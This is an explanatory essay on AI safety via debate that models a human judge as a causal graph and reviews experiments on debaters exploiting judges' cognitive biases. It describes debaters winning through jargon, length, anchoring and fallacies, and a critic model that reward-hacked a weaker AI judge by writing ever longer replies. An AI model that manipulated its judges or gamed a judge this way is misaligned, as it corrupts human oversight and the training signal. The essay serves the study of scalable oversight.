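# Specifying a causal model of a human judge's reasoning and bias

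## A debate judge drawn as a causal graph

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the training process rewards the winner. The method can work only as well as the judge does. A debater may win because its argument helped the judge see which answer is correct, or because it frightened the judge or overwhelmed the judge with text. Developers who want to reward only legitimate persuasion need an account of how a speech affects the verdict. They can write this account as a causal graph of the judge's thinking, in which arrows run from the speech, through states such as understanding or alarm, to the verdict. Each influence also needs a label that marks it as truth-tracking, bias, or a mixture, and the labeled graph is a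 specification of the judge.

### Why everything rests on the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Each agent answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge names the winner. In the paper's running example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the Alaska agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to weigh every fact about every destination, because the agents steer the exchange to the point that decides the answer.

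The method relies on the fact that people can often recognise a flaw they could not have found. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, in which a fast algorithm replaces the human. An algorithm that can only check a single proposed solution handles the problems in the class NP. If it instead judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that computer scientists believe is much larger.

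Whether anything similar holds for people depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question, and their own test was modest. The judge was a neural network that identified handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest agent won on 88.9 per cent of the images. But the agents could not lie about the pixels themselves, and a digit classifier, unlike a human judge, has no fears or loyalties for a liar to exploit.

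They were openly uneasy about human judges. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks, and they conceded that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Their complexity argument implies some threshold of judging ability above which debate works, and they left open whether people exceed it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the idea of a minimum threshold. Later versions of debate still rely on a human. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a recursive form in which the debaters move to ever smaller sub-problems and a human decides the last one.

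A judge's errors can be random or systematic. The essay *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the human as an oracle whose answers vary at random, and asks that a debate protocol stay safe under both kinds of error. Repeating a question often enough deals with random error, but a systematic error returns each time, and a debater in training can learn to rely on it. Bias here means a systematic departure from a standard of good judgment, which has to be stated for the term to mean much.

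In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, then asked them again after showing them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not produce a similar gain.

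Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave each of 369 people one written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a weakness in judgment: jargon, length, fallacious reasoning, or anchoring, which relies on the influence of whatever the judge heard first. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure measures the effect of rhetoric already selected for its persuasiveness. This selection is less of a flaw than it might seem, because training would select rhetoric in much the same way.

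These results are compatible because debate can make judges more accurate on average and still reward a debater for style. Both effects appeared in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. When they added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did without one. In early runs, however, the critic's replies grew longer and longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues concede that it also kept the critic from saying enough, or saying it clearly enough.

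### The single node in the debate diagram

A more precise remedy would keep the explanation and remove only the undue weight. To do that, a designer has to represent the two as separate routes to the verdict. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. Each variable has a function that sets its value from the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a chance term. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

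Intervening on a judge's alarm differs from observing it. Judges who feel alarmed about a drug may vote against it more often only because they already distrusted its maker. If an experimenter instead causes alarm in randomly chosen judges, that distrust no longer affects who feels alarmed, and the remaining change in votes is the effect of the alarm itself.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the quantities it tries to maximise, called utilities. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew the main AI safety proposals of the time as such diagrams so that readers could compare them. Their diagram of debate has a node for the user's question, a node for each statement by each system, and a reward node for each system. A single node, J, sits between the statements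 and the rewards and represents the user's judgment. It combines the user's comprehension, trust, fatigue and fear. This was detailed enough for comparing proposals, and Everitt and colleagues note that a modeller may merge or split variables, trading the big picture against detail.

The choice matters when we ask what a debater has reason to influence. Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if being able to set that variable separately would change its expected reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates a simple graphical test: a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when some directed path leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the agent's utility. *MONA* (2025) uses the test to show that its training method leaves an agent with no incentive to control later states of its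 environment. The test covers only one agent making one decision, as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) points out. In a debate, we can therefore apply it to only one statement at a time, holding fixed the opponent's strategy and the debater's own later strategy.

In the debate diagram, a path runs from every statement to the judgment J and from J to the reward, so each debater has an incentive to control the judgment. This is desirable, because a debate would be pointless if no speech could change the verdict. But the diagram shows the same incentive whether a debater explains or intimidates. With a single node J, a designer can only include or remove a statement's whole effect on the judgment, and removing it leaves nothing to train on. To separate persuasion from manipulation, the designer has to split J into several nodes that show how the judge reaches the judgment.

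### Effects along chosen paths

When a speech can affect the judge through several routes, the designer needs to know how much of the effect each route carries. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives a method for working this out, and one of his examples is discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect the decision directly, through prejudice, and indirectly, through qualifications. A court wants to know about the direct effect, that is, whether the employer would have acted the same if the applicant had been of the other sex and everything else had been the same. To calculate this, Pearl changes the applicant's sex in the equation for hiring and keeps the qualifications at the level they would have had without the change.

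The indirect part is harder to isolate because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed. Pearl's solution switches off paths instead. An equation that receives a value along an excluded arrow uses the value it would have received under the reference condition, while changes pass along the included arrows as usual. The result is a path-specific effect, the part of a cause's effect that travels along the chosen paths.

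For a judge, let s₁ be the speech under study and s₀ a reference speech. Let U(s) be the judge's understanding after speech s, A(s) the judge's alarm after it, and V(u, a) the verdict that follows from understanding u and alarm a. Understanding and alarm are mediators, variables on a causal path between the speech and the verdict. The effect of s₁ that runs through understanding is

E[V(U(s₁), A(s₀))] − E[V(U(s₀), A(s₀))],

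where E stands for the average over judges and over chance. The effect through alarm has the same form, with A(s₁) in place of A(s₀) and understanding left at U(s₀).

V(U(s₁), A(s₀)) is a nested counterfactual that combines the understanding one speech would produce with the alarm a different speech would produce. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such terms cross-world. Estimating one takes assumptions about the graph as well as data, because no judge hears both speeches for the first time. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains that if a permitted and a forbidden path share a mediator, that mediator would have to take its values under both speeches at once.

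### A debate about a drug

Suppose two systems debate whether a drug is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe can give a plain speech or a vivid one about the same trial data. After the plain speech, the judge understands the evidence with probability 0.5 and feels alarm with probability 0.2. After the vivid speech, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. The speech affects the verdict only through understanding and alarm, which are independent of each other given the speech. The probability that the judge rules the drug unsafe is 0.2, plus 0.4 if the judge understands the evidence, plus 0.3 if the judge feels alarm.

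| Understanding as after the | Alarm as after the | Chance of "unsafe" | Change from plain speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain speech | plain speech | 0.2 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.46 | none |
| vivid speech | plain speech | 0.2 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.50 | 0.04 |
| plain speech | vivid speech | 0.2 + 0.20 + 0.21 = 0.61 | 0.15 |
| vivid speech | vivid speech | 0.2 + 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.65 | 0.19 |

An experimenter could observe the top and bottom rows by giving each speech to a different group of judges. The middle rows are the nested counterfactuals. The total effect of choosing the vivid speech is 0.19, of which 0.04 runs through understanding and 0.15 through alarm.

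The parts add up to the total here because the formula for the verdict is a sum. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up in linear models, but not necessarily in nonlinear ones. If alarm moved the verdict only in judges who understood the evidence, the same probabilities would give a total effect of 0.136, with 0.046 through understanding and 0.075 through alarm. The remaining 0.015 would arise only when understanding and alarm change together.

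Even in the simple version, the arithmetic doesn't show how much of the 0.19 is manipulation. Suppose the vivid speech described patients who died of liver failure. A judge who becomes alarmed may have grasped how grave the harm is, which a column of percentages had not conveyed. Alarm would then be a truth-tracking influence, one that moves the verdict towards the correct answer because that answer is correct, and none of the 0.19 would be manipulation. Or the imagery alone may have caused the alarm, and would have done so just as readily for a harmless drug. Alarm would then be a bias, by the standard that a verdict should respond to the evidence on safety, and the 0.15 that passes through it, nearly four fifths of the effect, would be manipulation. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases, so whether the 0.15 counts as manipulation depends entirely on how someone labels alarm.

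### Training on some paths and not others

Farquhar and colleagues show how training could use such a label. They call a part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their path-specific objective rewards an agent only for the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. The designer chooses a default action, works out what values the delicate variables would have taken after it, and scores the agent's actual choice as though the variables had those values.

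In one of their toy examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can barge the person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects the 10. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

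The drug debate works the same way. If the designer marks alarm as delicate and takes the plain speech as the default, the vivid speech scores 0.50 instead of 0.65. That can change which speech a debater learns to give. Suppose a third speech, slower and clearer, raises the chance of understanding to 0.8 and leaves the chance of alarm at 0.2, so that the verdict is "unsafe" with probability 0.58. Ordinary training favors the vivid speech, 0.65 to 0.58, while the path-specific objective favors the clear one, 0.58 to 0.50. This is attractive if the alarm was a bias. If the alarm was tracking the truth, the objective has trained the debater to leave out something the judge needed to feel. The objective removes the incentive to alarm the judge, but alarm can persist as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) deliberately includes this kind of influence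 in its broader notion of incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that before a designer can start, someone has to define the causal graph and its variables, which is difficult in real settings "where it is unclear how to carve up reality." Someone also has to decide what is delicate, which they call "a complicated ethical decision." In their simulation of a content recommender, they treat users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty to the platform. They assume that it is wrong to try to shape people's tastes but fine to win their loyalty with good service, and many people would draw that line differently.

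Both difficulties are greater for a human judge than for a person standing on a path. The modeller chose to separate understanding from alarm, and another might merge them into one variable, the judge's grasp of how serious the harm is. The model would then no longer separate the 0.04 from the 0.15, and one label would cover the whole 0.19, which repeats the problem with node J on a smaller scale. A modeller who keeps understanding and alarm separate still has to say whether alarm at a dangerous drug is a bias, and by what standard. Whether debate can reward persuasion without rewarding manipulation therefore depends on how well anyone can choose the variables for a human judge and justify the labels.

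## Choosing which parts of the judge's thinking to draw

To break the single node J into parts, a designer first lists the states of the judge that a speech can change and that the verdict depends on. In the drug debate, these include understanding and alarm, and probably trust in each debater and how much of the exchange the judge remembers at the end. The list also needs states the judge had before the debate, such as distrust of the drug's maker, because these can affect both the judge's reaction to the speech and the vote.

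The designer next chooses which arrows to draw, and leaving one out is a stronger claim than including it. Including an arrow from understanding to alarm only allows that grasping the evidence may frighten the judge, an effect that could be zero, whereas leaving it out assumes that the effect is zero. The drug debate example left this arrow out, so the speech had only two routes to the verdict. Adding it creates a third route, from the speech through understanding to alarm and then to the verdict. A designer who blocks everything that passes through alarm would then also block some of the influence of what the judge learned.

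UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, offers a starting list of variables. It traces systematic error in human supervision to idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. Priors and attention can go directly into a graph because every judge has some of each, whether the judging goes well or badly, but a cognitive bias cannot, because calling an influence a bias already evaluates it. For example, the length of a speech and the judge's impression that one side has a lot of evidence are both variables, while "verbosity bias" is a label for the influence of length on the verdict. Whether that label applies depends on a standard for how much length should count, so a designer who draws verbosity bias as a node has assumed that the influence is a bias before examining it. Style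 may deserve some weight, since UK AISI notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone or crispness even when they lack the expertise.

### How finely to cut

Much of the philosophy of variable choice starts from interventionism, a theory of causation best known in James Woodward's version. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every variable off the path from X to Y stays fixed. This definition assumes that the set of variables has already been chosen. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) objects that Woodward's account does not effectively constrain that choice. She concludes that the account cannot show why the abstract explanations of biology or psychology are sometimes the best ones. Anyone modeling a judge faces the same problem, because "emotion", "alarm" and "fear of liver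 failure" could each appear in a correct causal graph, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

One candidate for the missing constraint is proportionality, which requires changes in the cause to correspond to changes in the effect. McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* defends a strong version of it. If alarm affects the verdict and amusement does not, a single node for emotion is too coarse, because a judge's emotion can change without changing the verdict. If fear of liver failure and fear of heart failure affect the verdict equally, separate nodes for them are too fine. McDonald also relies on two conditions for a variable's values: together they must cover every possibility, and no two can hold at once. The second condition rules out a single node for "what persuaded the judge" with the values "evidence" and "style". Both can persuade the same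 judge, so each needs its own node.

Lining up with the verdict is not enough, as an example about cholesterol helps show. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who find that total cholesterol causes heart disease, without knowing that it consists of LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their invented figures, a person with high LDL and low HDL has a 0.8 chance of heart disease, while a person with low LDL and high HDL has a 0.1 chance, though both have medium total cholesterol. The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium therefore depends on how one sets it, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would not expose the problem. It would give one figure for whatever mixture its drug happened to produce, and the researchers could not tell from the results that a different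 drug could reverse them. Spirtes and Scheines think it more informative to report the whole range of possible effects, or to admit that one can't tell.

Alarm at a drug may be a total of this kind, the sum of alarm at a harm the judge has grasped and alarm at frightening images. Spirtes and Scheines also construct a case in which both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give the same 0.3 chance of heart disease, but the chance of a different disease still depends on the mixture. Similarly, suppose both kinds of alarm raise the probability of an "unsafe" verdict by 0.3, as in the table for the drug debate. A single node for alarm then predicts verdicts as well as two nodes would, but we learn much less from it about accuracy, because only alarm at a grasped harm depends on the drug's being harmful.

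As a working rule, this suggests splitting a node when its parts would receive different labels, even if they move the verdict by the same amount. Dong (2022) gives some support for this in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposing that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying that effect. A specification covers effects on the correctness of verdicts as well as on the verdicts themselves, so it needs finer variables than a forecast of votes does. One drawback of the rule is that labels depend on a standard of good judgment, so a designer cannot finish choosing variables before considering that standard.

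### What an experimenter can observe and change

Some variables in the graph can be observed directly, such as the number of words in a speech or which side spoke first. Others have to be measured indirectly. A quiz can test whether the judge understood the evidence, but only the parts it covers, and alarm has to be inferred from the judge's reports or from bodily signs such as heart rate. These variables all look the same in a graph, but an error in measuring alarm will carry over into any estimate of the effect that runs through it.

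Changing a mental state is even harder than observing one. *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (Eronen, 2020) argues that interventions on psychological variables are typically "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. They are also typically soft, meaning that they influence the target without fixing its value. The vivid speech in the drug debate had both defects. It was soft because it raised the chance of alarm from 0.2 to only 0.7, whereas the intervention do(alarm = present) would have raised it to 1. It was fat-handed because it also raised the chance of understanding. The two routes could still be separated because every probability in the example was stipulated. An experimenter with real judges would have to measure both understanding and alarm, and hope that the speech had not also changed something else, such as trust.

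Psychologists often add a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the intended state changed. A check on alarm can confirm that alarm rose, but it cannot rule out that something else rose with it. *Making inferential leaps* (2022), a later article that cites Eronen's paper, reports that a review by Chester and Lasko found most manipulations were either unvalidated or assessed only by checks on the intended state. It is unclear how much one can infer from fat-handed interventions. In a 2018 conference version with the same title, Eronen wrote that no conceptual tools existed for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. In the published paper, Eronen says more cautiously that the extent of their usefulness is unknown.

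Eronen also notes that experiments in psychology usually establish causes for a population, and these do not carry over to individuals. Long speeches might sway judges on average while leaving half of them unmoved. This may be tolerable in training, where a debater meets many judges and learns what works on the whole, but it matters more when someone wants to know whether a particular verdict was sound.

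### Four biases in a detective story

Liu and colleagues, for example, chose the biases for their experiment by reviewing work on human adjudication, language models as evaluators and algorithmic decisions, and keeping the biases that appeared in at least two sources. They then dropped those that were hard to manipulate through text alone, such as confirmation bias. That left anchoring, verbosity, overlooked fallacies and jargon.

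This is a sensible procedure for an experiment, which needs something to manipulate. But a specification that copied the list would be incomplete, because the four items leave out emotion and the judge's existing beliefs. Those beliefs were dropped because they are hard to set by text, but they may still affect the verdict. They were also Irving and colleagues' original worry about human judges. A debater can exploit a belief without changing it, by choosing arguments that suit it.

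The debates concerned four short mysteries about a missing quarterback, a stolen necklace, a missing briefcase and a stolen trophy. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides recounted the facts, made their accusations and then gave rebuttals. The judges read only the debate, not the original story. Liu and colleagues wrote one plain debate per story, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in each of the four styles. They did this for both sides and in two versions, which gives 17 debates per story and 68 in all. Each style was used as often for the true side as for the false side, so debaters using it did not win merely by being right more often.

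Judges could earn a 50-cent bonus for the right answer. Liu and colleagues dropped 31 of the 400 submissions they collected, 29 of them from people who read faster than 400 words a minute. Their preregistered plan had not specified that limit. The separate estimates for the four styles are much less certain than the overall shift of 8.6 points.

| Style | What the manipulated side did | Judges | Shift in points (95% interval) |
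|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | kept returning to one fact from its opening | 74 | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Verbosity | added a second supporting reason | 72 | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| Overlooked fallacies | linked the same facts by fallacious reasoning | 76 | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | restated ordinary facts in technical or legal terms | 75 | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |

Every interval in the table includes zero, and a test for differences between the four styles was not significant (p = 0.956). The experiment is therefore good evidence that the styles as a group move verdicts, but it provides little evidence about any one of them. The data don't support drawing a separate arrow for each style. Halving the width of the intervals would take four times the sample, or about 300 judges per style. The fallacy condition also combines seven fallacies, including the straw man, the false dilemma and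 the hasty generalisation, and an even split would leave about eleven judges for each. Following the rule about labels leads to finer nodes, but each extra node makes the estimates less precise.

The 8.6-point average hides an asymmetry in the raw figures. Side A, which always spoke first, won 66.9 per cent of verdicts when its own speeches were manipulated and 49.7 per cent when its opponent's were. The average is half that gap. In the plain debates, side A won 70.8 per cent. Manipulating the first speaker's case therefore brought no visible gain over the plain version, while manipulating the second speaker's case lowered the first speaker's win rate by 21 points. The statistical model assumes that manipulation helps either side equally, measured in log-odds, and on that assumption estimates side A's win rate in plain debates at 61 per cent. Only 72 judges read a plain debate, so the difference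 may be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with manipulation helping only the side that speaks second.

### What each manipulation changed

Verbosity has the largest estimate in the table and is the hardest of the four to interpret. Liu and colleagues define verbosity bias as a preference for longer responses whether or not the added content improves them. But their long speeches contained an additional reason, with its own facts and an explanation of why those facts mattered. In one example, the short speech connects a suspect to a garden through muddy footprints, and the long one adds that someone saw him near a gate whose latch was broken. A judge who finds the long speech stronger may think that two pieces of evidence are better than one, which is not a bias by most standards of good judgment.

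Two further versions would change these variables one at a time. One would lengthen the speech without adding a reason, and the other would add the reason but trim the wording elsewhere to keep the length constant. Outside an experiment, the two variables will often change together, as they did under the word limit that Kenton and colleagues imposed on their critic.

The anchoring condition doesn't match its name either, but for a different reason. The manipulated side picked one fact from its opening speech and measured everything else against it. This changed the emphasis but not what the judge heard first, because the opening speeches were identical in every version of a story. The added emphasis might exploit a weakness in the judge, but it might also be good advocacy if the fact deserves the attention.

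The jargon manipulation comes closest to changing only one thing, since the speeches restated the same facts and added no evidence. But technical language can make a speaker seem more expert and also make the speech harder to follow. These two effects could push the verdict in opposite directions, in which case the estimate of 7.2 points would be their net effect. The experiment cannot separate them because its only measure of comprehension was a single question about the central event of the story.

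Two filters then changed the speeches further. First, an AI judge scored each side's debating out of 30, with logic and evidence among the criteria. Both sides needed at least 27, so a fallacious speech survived only if the judge still rated its debating highly. Second, six AI judges screened the debates, and Liu and colleagues regenerated any debate that moved none of the six towards the manipulated side or moved even one away from it. The speeches that reached human judges therefore had the named style as well as any other features of the wording that had helped to sway a model.

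The results of this screening include a small example of an ambiguous manipulation. In two versions of the stolen trophy debate, the side that accuses an innocent man uses jargon. Five of the six AI judges picked the culprit in the plain debate. One jargon version changed one of those five verdicts, and the other changed all five. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because each model judged each debate only once. Still, a graph would record both versions as "jargon present", and an average over them would describe these two texts more than jargon in general. Filtering for persuasive speeches can help show that debate has a weakness, but it makes the variable responsible harder to identify.

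### Speaking order

Liu and colleagues treated speaking order as part of the debate's design rather than as a bias, but the difference associated with it is larger than any in their table. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent. Speaking order should be an excellent variable for a causal graph because anyone can observe it and an experimenter can reverse it without changing the wording of the evidence.

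The experiment did not vary the speaking order within a story. The true side spoke first in every debate about the quarterback and the necklace, and second in every debate about the briefcase and the trophy. Liu and colleagues say that their balanced design allows them to estimate the effect of position without confounding. The design does balance the manipulations, since each style appears on both sides of every story, but it does not balance the position of the true side. Comparing debates where the true side spoke first with those where it spoke second therefore also compares two stories with two others. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations they analysed, accuracy was 72 per cent for the quarterback and 66 per cent for the necklace, against 51 per cent for the trophy and 29 per cent for the briefcase, but the first two stories may just have been easier.

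Some of their other data count against that explanation. Readers of the full stories on a mystery website had voted on each suspect's guilt. Their votes separated the culprit from the innocent suspect by a wide margin for the quarterback and the trophy, and by a narrower one for the necklace and the briefcase. Each speaking order therefore had one easy story and one harder story. The six AI judges, reading the plain debates, did better on the stories where the true side spoke second (8 of 12 verdicts correct) than on those where it spoke first (5 of 12). Neither comparison is decisive, because the website's readers saw a different text and the AI judges may have preferences about order of their own. An order effect seems likely, but its size will be unknown until someone runs the same stories with the speakers swapped. If the effect is real, what judges heard first influenced them in every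 debate, including those that Liu and colleagues used as the unbiased baseline.

### Noticing a bias and citing a clue

A designer might also want a node for whether the judge has noticed a manipulation, since a judge who notices one could discount it. The experiment seems at first to support this, because the 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent among the other judges of manipulated debates. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges may have discounted the argument because they recognised the bias.

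The arrow could also run from the verdict to noticing bias. The experimenters asked about bias only after the verdict, so as not to put judges on their guard, and a judge who has just rejected one side's case may be readier to call that side biased. The other data give little sign that judges really detected bias. They reported noticing it in 55 per cent of the manipulated debates and 49 per cent of the unmanipulated ones. Those who named the right side as biased were no more accurate about the culprit, at 52 per cent against 51. Self-reported confidence was no better a guide, since the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A cleaner test would warn a random half of the judges before they read, so that the experimenter influences whether they notice bias. But a warning is also fat-handed, because it may make judges suspicious of everybody.

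The written explanations raise a similar difficulty. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who relied on anything else. This difference is weak grounds for drawing a node for attention to physical evidence and labelling its influence truth-tracking, because it is a correlation among judges who chose to explain themselves, and it varies widely between stories. Of the 56 judges who cited physical evidence, 53 had read about the necklace or the quarterback, the two stories with the highest accuracy. In the necklace story, they were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the others. In the quarterback story the relation reversed, and they were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others.

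The clues in the necklace story may explain the difference. Heel marks in a carpet gave the thief away, while the innocent colonel's large coat pockets led judges to think about who could have hidden a necklace. In that story, judges who cited physical evidence had mostly noticed the heel marks. Citing physical evidence did not protect judges against the manipulations. In manipulated debates across all the stories, 69 per cent of the judges who cited it sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 62 per cent of all judges who explained their verdicts. A variable such as "attends to the clue that separates the two suspects" would probably have a steadier relation to accuracy. But an experimenter can measure it only in a story whose solution is already known, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

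## Why a judge's verdicts do not show which influences are biases

Liu and colleagues observed each judge give one verdict on one debate. Suppose a developer instead knew the probability a judge would assign to each answer after every debate that two systems could hold. The developer could then calculate how much any change to a speech moves the verdict, whether the change adds a fact, a frightening image or another hundred words. But several accounts of the judge's reasoning would fit these probabilities equally well and still differ on which influences are biases. This problem is separate from measuring how much of an effect occurs through each causal path.

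### Aims and errors in observed behaviour

The best-known result of this kind is about preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. These methods usually assume that people act optimally apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. For example, a poor chess player can lose every game without wanting to lose.

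Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a method could learn a person's preferences and mistakes together. In their model, the policy π is the action the person takes in each situation, and the reward function R is a numerical measure of how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation cannot help.

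Every reward function is compatible with the behaviour. For any reward function R, we can choose a planner p that produces the policy π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" calls three of the compatible pairs of planner and reward function degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
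|---|---|---|
| produces π from any reward function | zero everywhere | wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for the rest | is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do |
| picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for the rest | always does what they least want |

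Nobody believes the degenerate pairs describe a real person, but preferring the simplest account does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and this measure favours the degenerate pairs. Applying p to R always yields π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π, and each degenerate pair needs only π and a few extra lines of code. A realistic account has to contain more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

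The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, supported by arguments but not proved. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any pair a short code. Even if the conjecture holds, simplicity gives us no reason to prefer a planner and reward function to the same pair with both signs reversed, because the reversal leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. For example, a bad chess player who wants to win can make the same moves as an expert who wants to lose.

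Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They connect this with Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". People routinely judge one another irrational, and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

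The details of a person's reasoning can help reveal what they want when their behaviour does not. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. The call is the same in both cases, but the steps leading to it differ. An observer who could see those steps would still have to know what each one represents. A causal graph of a judge describes steps of this kind, so a good fit to the verdicts cannot confirm it.

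### What carries over to a judge's beliefs

Unlike the observer of Alice, a developer running debates knows what the judge's behaviour is for. The judge's task is to pick the correct answer, which does not depend on what the judge wants. If judges accept this task, we can rule out the accounts on which they want nothing or want to be wrong. We can also reject the idea that whatever they decide is right, because a verdict can be false.

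Even when the judge's aim is fixed, the verdicts do not determine the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs, forgetfulness and limited foresight among the things that make a planner imperfect. A judge starts with an opinion, the prior, and revises it after hearing the speeches. A reasonable prior revised badly could produce the same verdict as an unusual prior revised correctly. Choosing between these explanations raises the same difficulty as choosing between reward functions.

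The judge can also be described like the perfectly rational person in the table, with every influence on the verdict treated as legitimate. For example, a judge who favours longer speeches may believe that debaters defending the truth usually have more to say. Given that belief, the judge is right to treat length as evidence.

Rationality limits such accounts more than it limits preferences, so the theorem about preferences doesn't settle the matter for beliefs. If judges know that a coin toss decided who speaks first, no opinion about the drug justifies favouring the first speaker. But to infer that judges who favour the first speaker are biased, we still have to assume that they believed what they heard about the coin. A small example shows that the problem remains for beliefs.

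### Two judges with the same verdicts

Suppose the debate is about whether a drug is safe. A judge who updates correctly follows Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the drug is safe, divided by its probability if the drug is unsafe. A ratio of 0.5 means the evidence favours "unsafe" by two to one.

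Ruth begins with odds of 4 that the drug is safe, because she knows something about drugs of this type, and she updates correctly. Tom begins with odds of 1, but he takes the drug and hopes that it is safe, so he gives any evidence in the debate four times the correct likelihood ratio. If the correct ratio is 0.5, Ruth's odds become 4 × 0.5 = 2, and Tom's become 1 × (4 × 0.5) = 2. Both now think that the drug is safe with probability two thirds.

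| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Ruth's probability of "safe" | Tom's probability of "safe" | A judge with prior odds of 1 and no hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Ruth and Tom agree in every row, and would agree for any other likelihood ratio. Randomly assigning them different speeches would not distinguish them, because they respond to every speech in the same way. The data determine only the product of the prior odds and the distortion, which is 4. Prior odds of 2 with a distortion of 2 would fit equally well, and so would prior odds of 8 with a distortion of one half.

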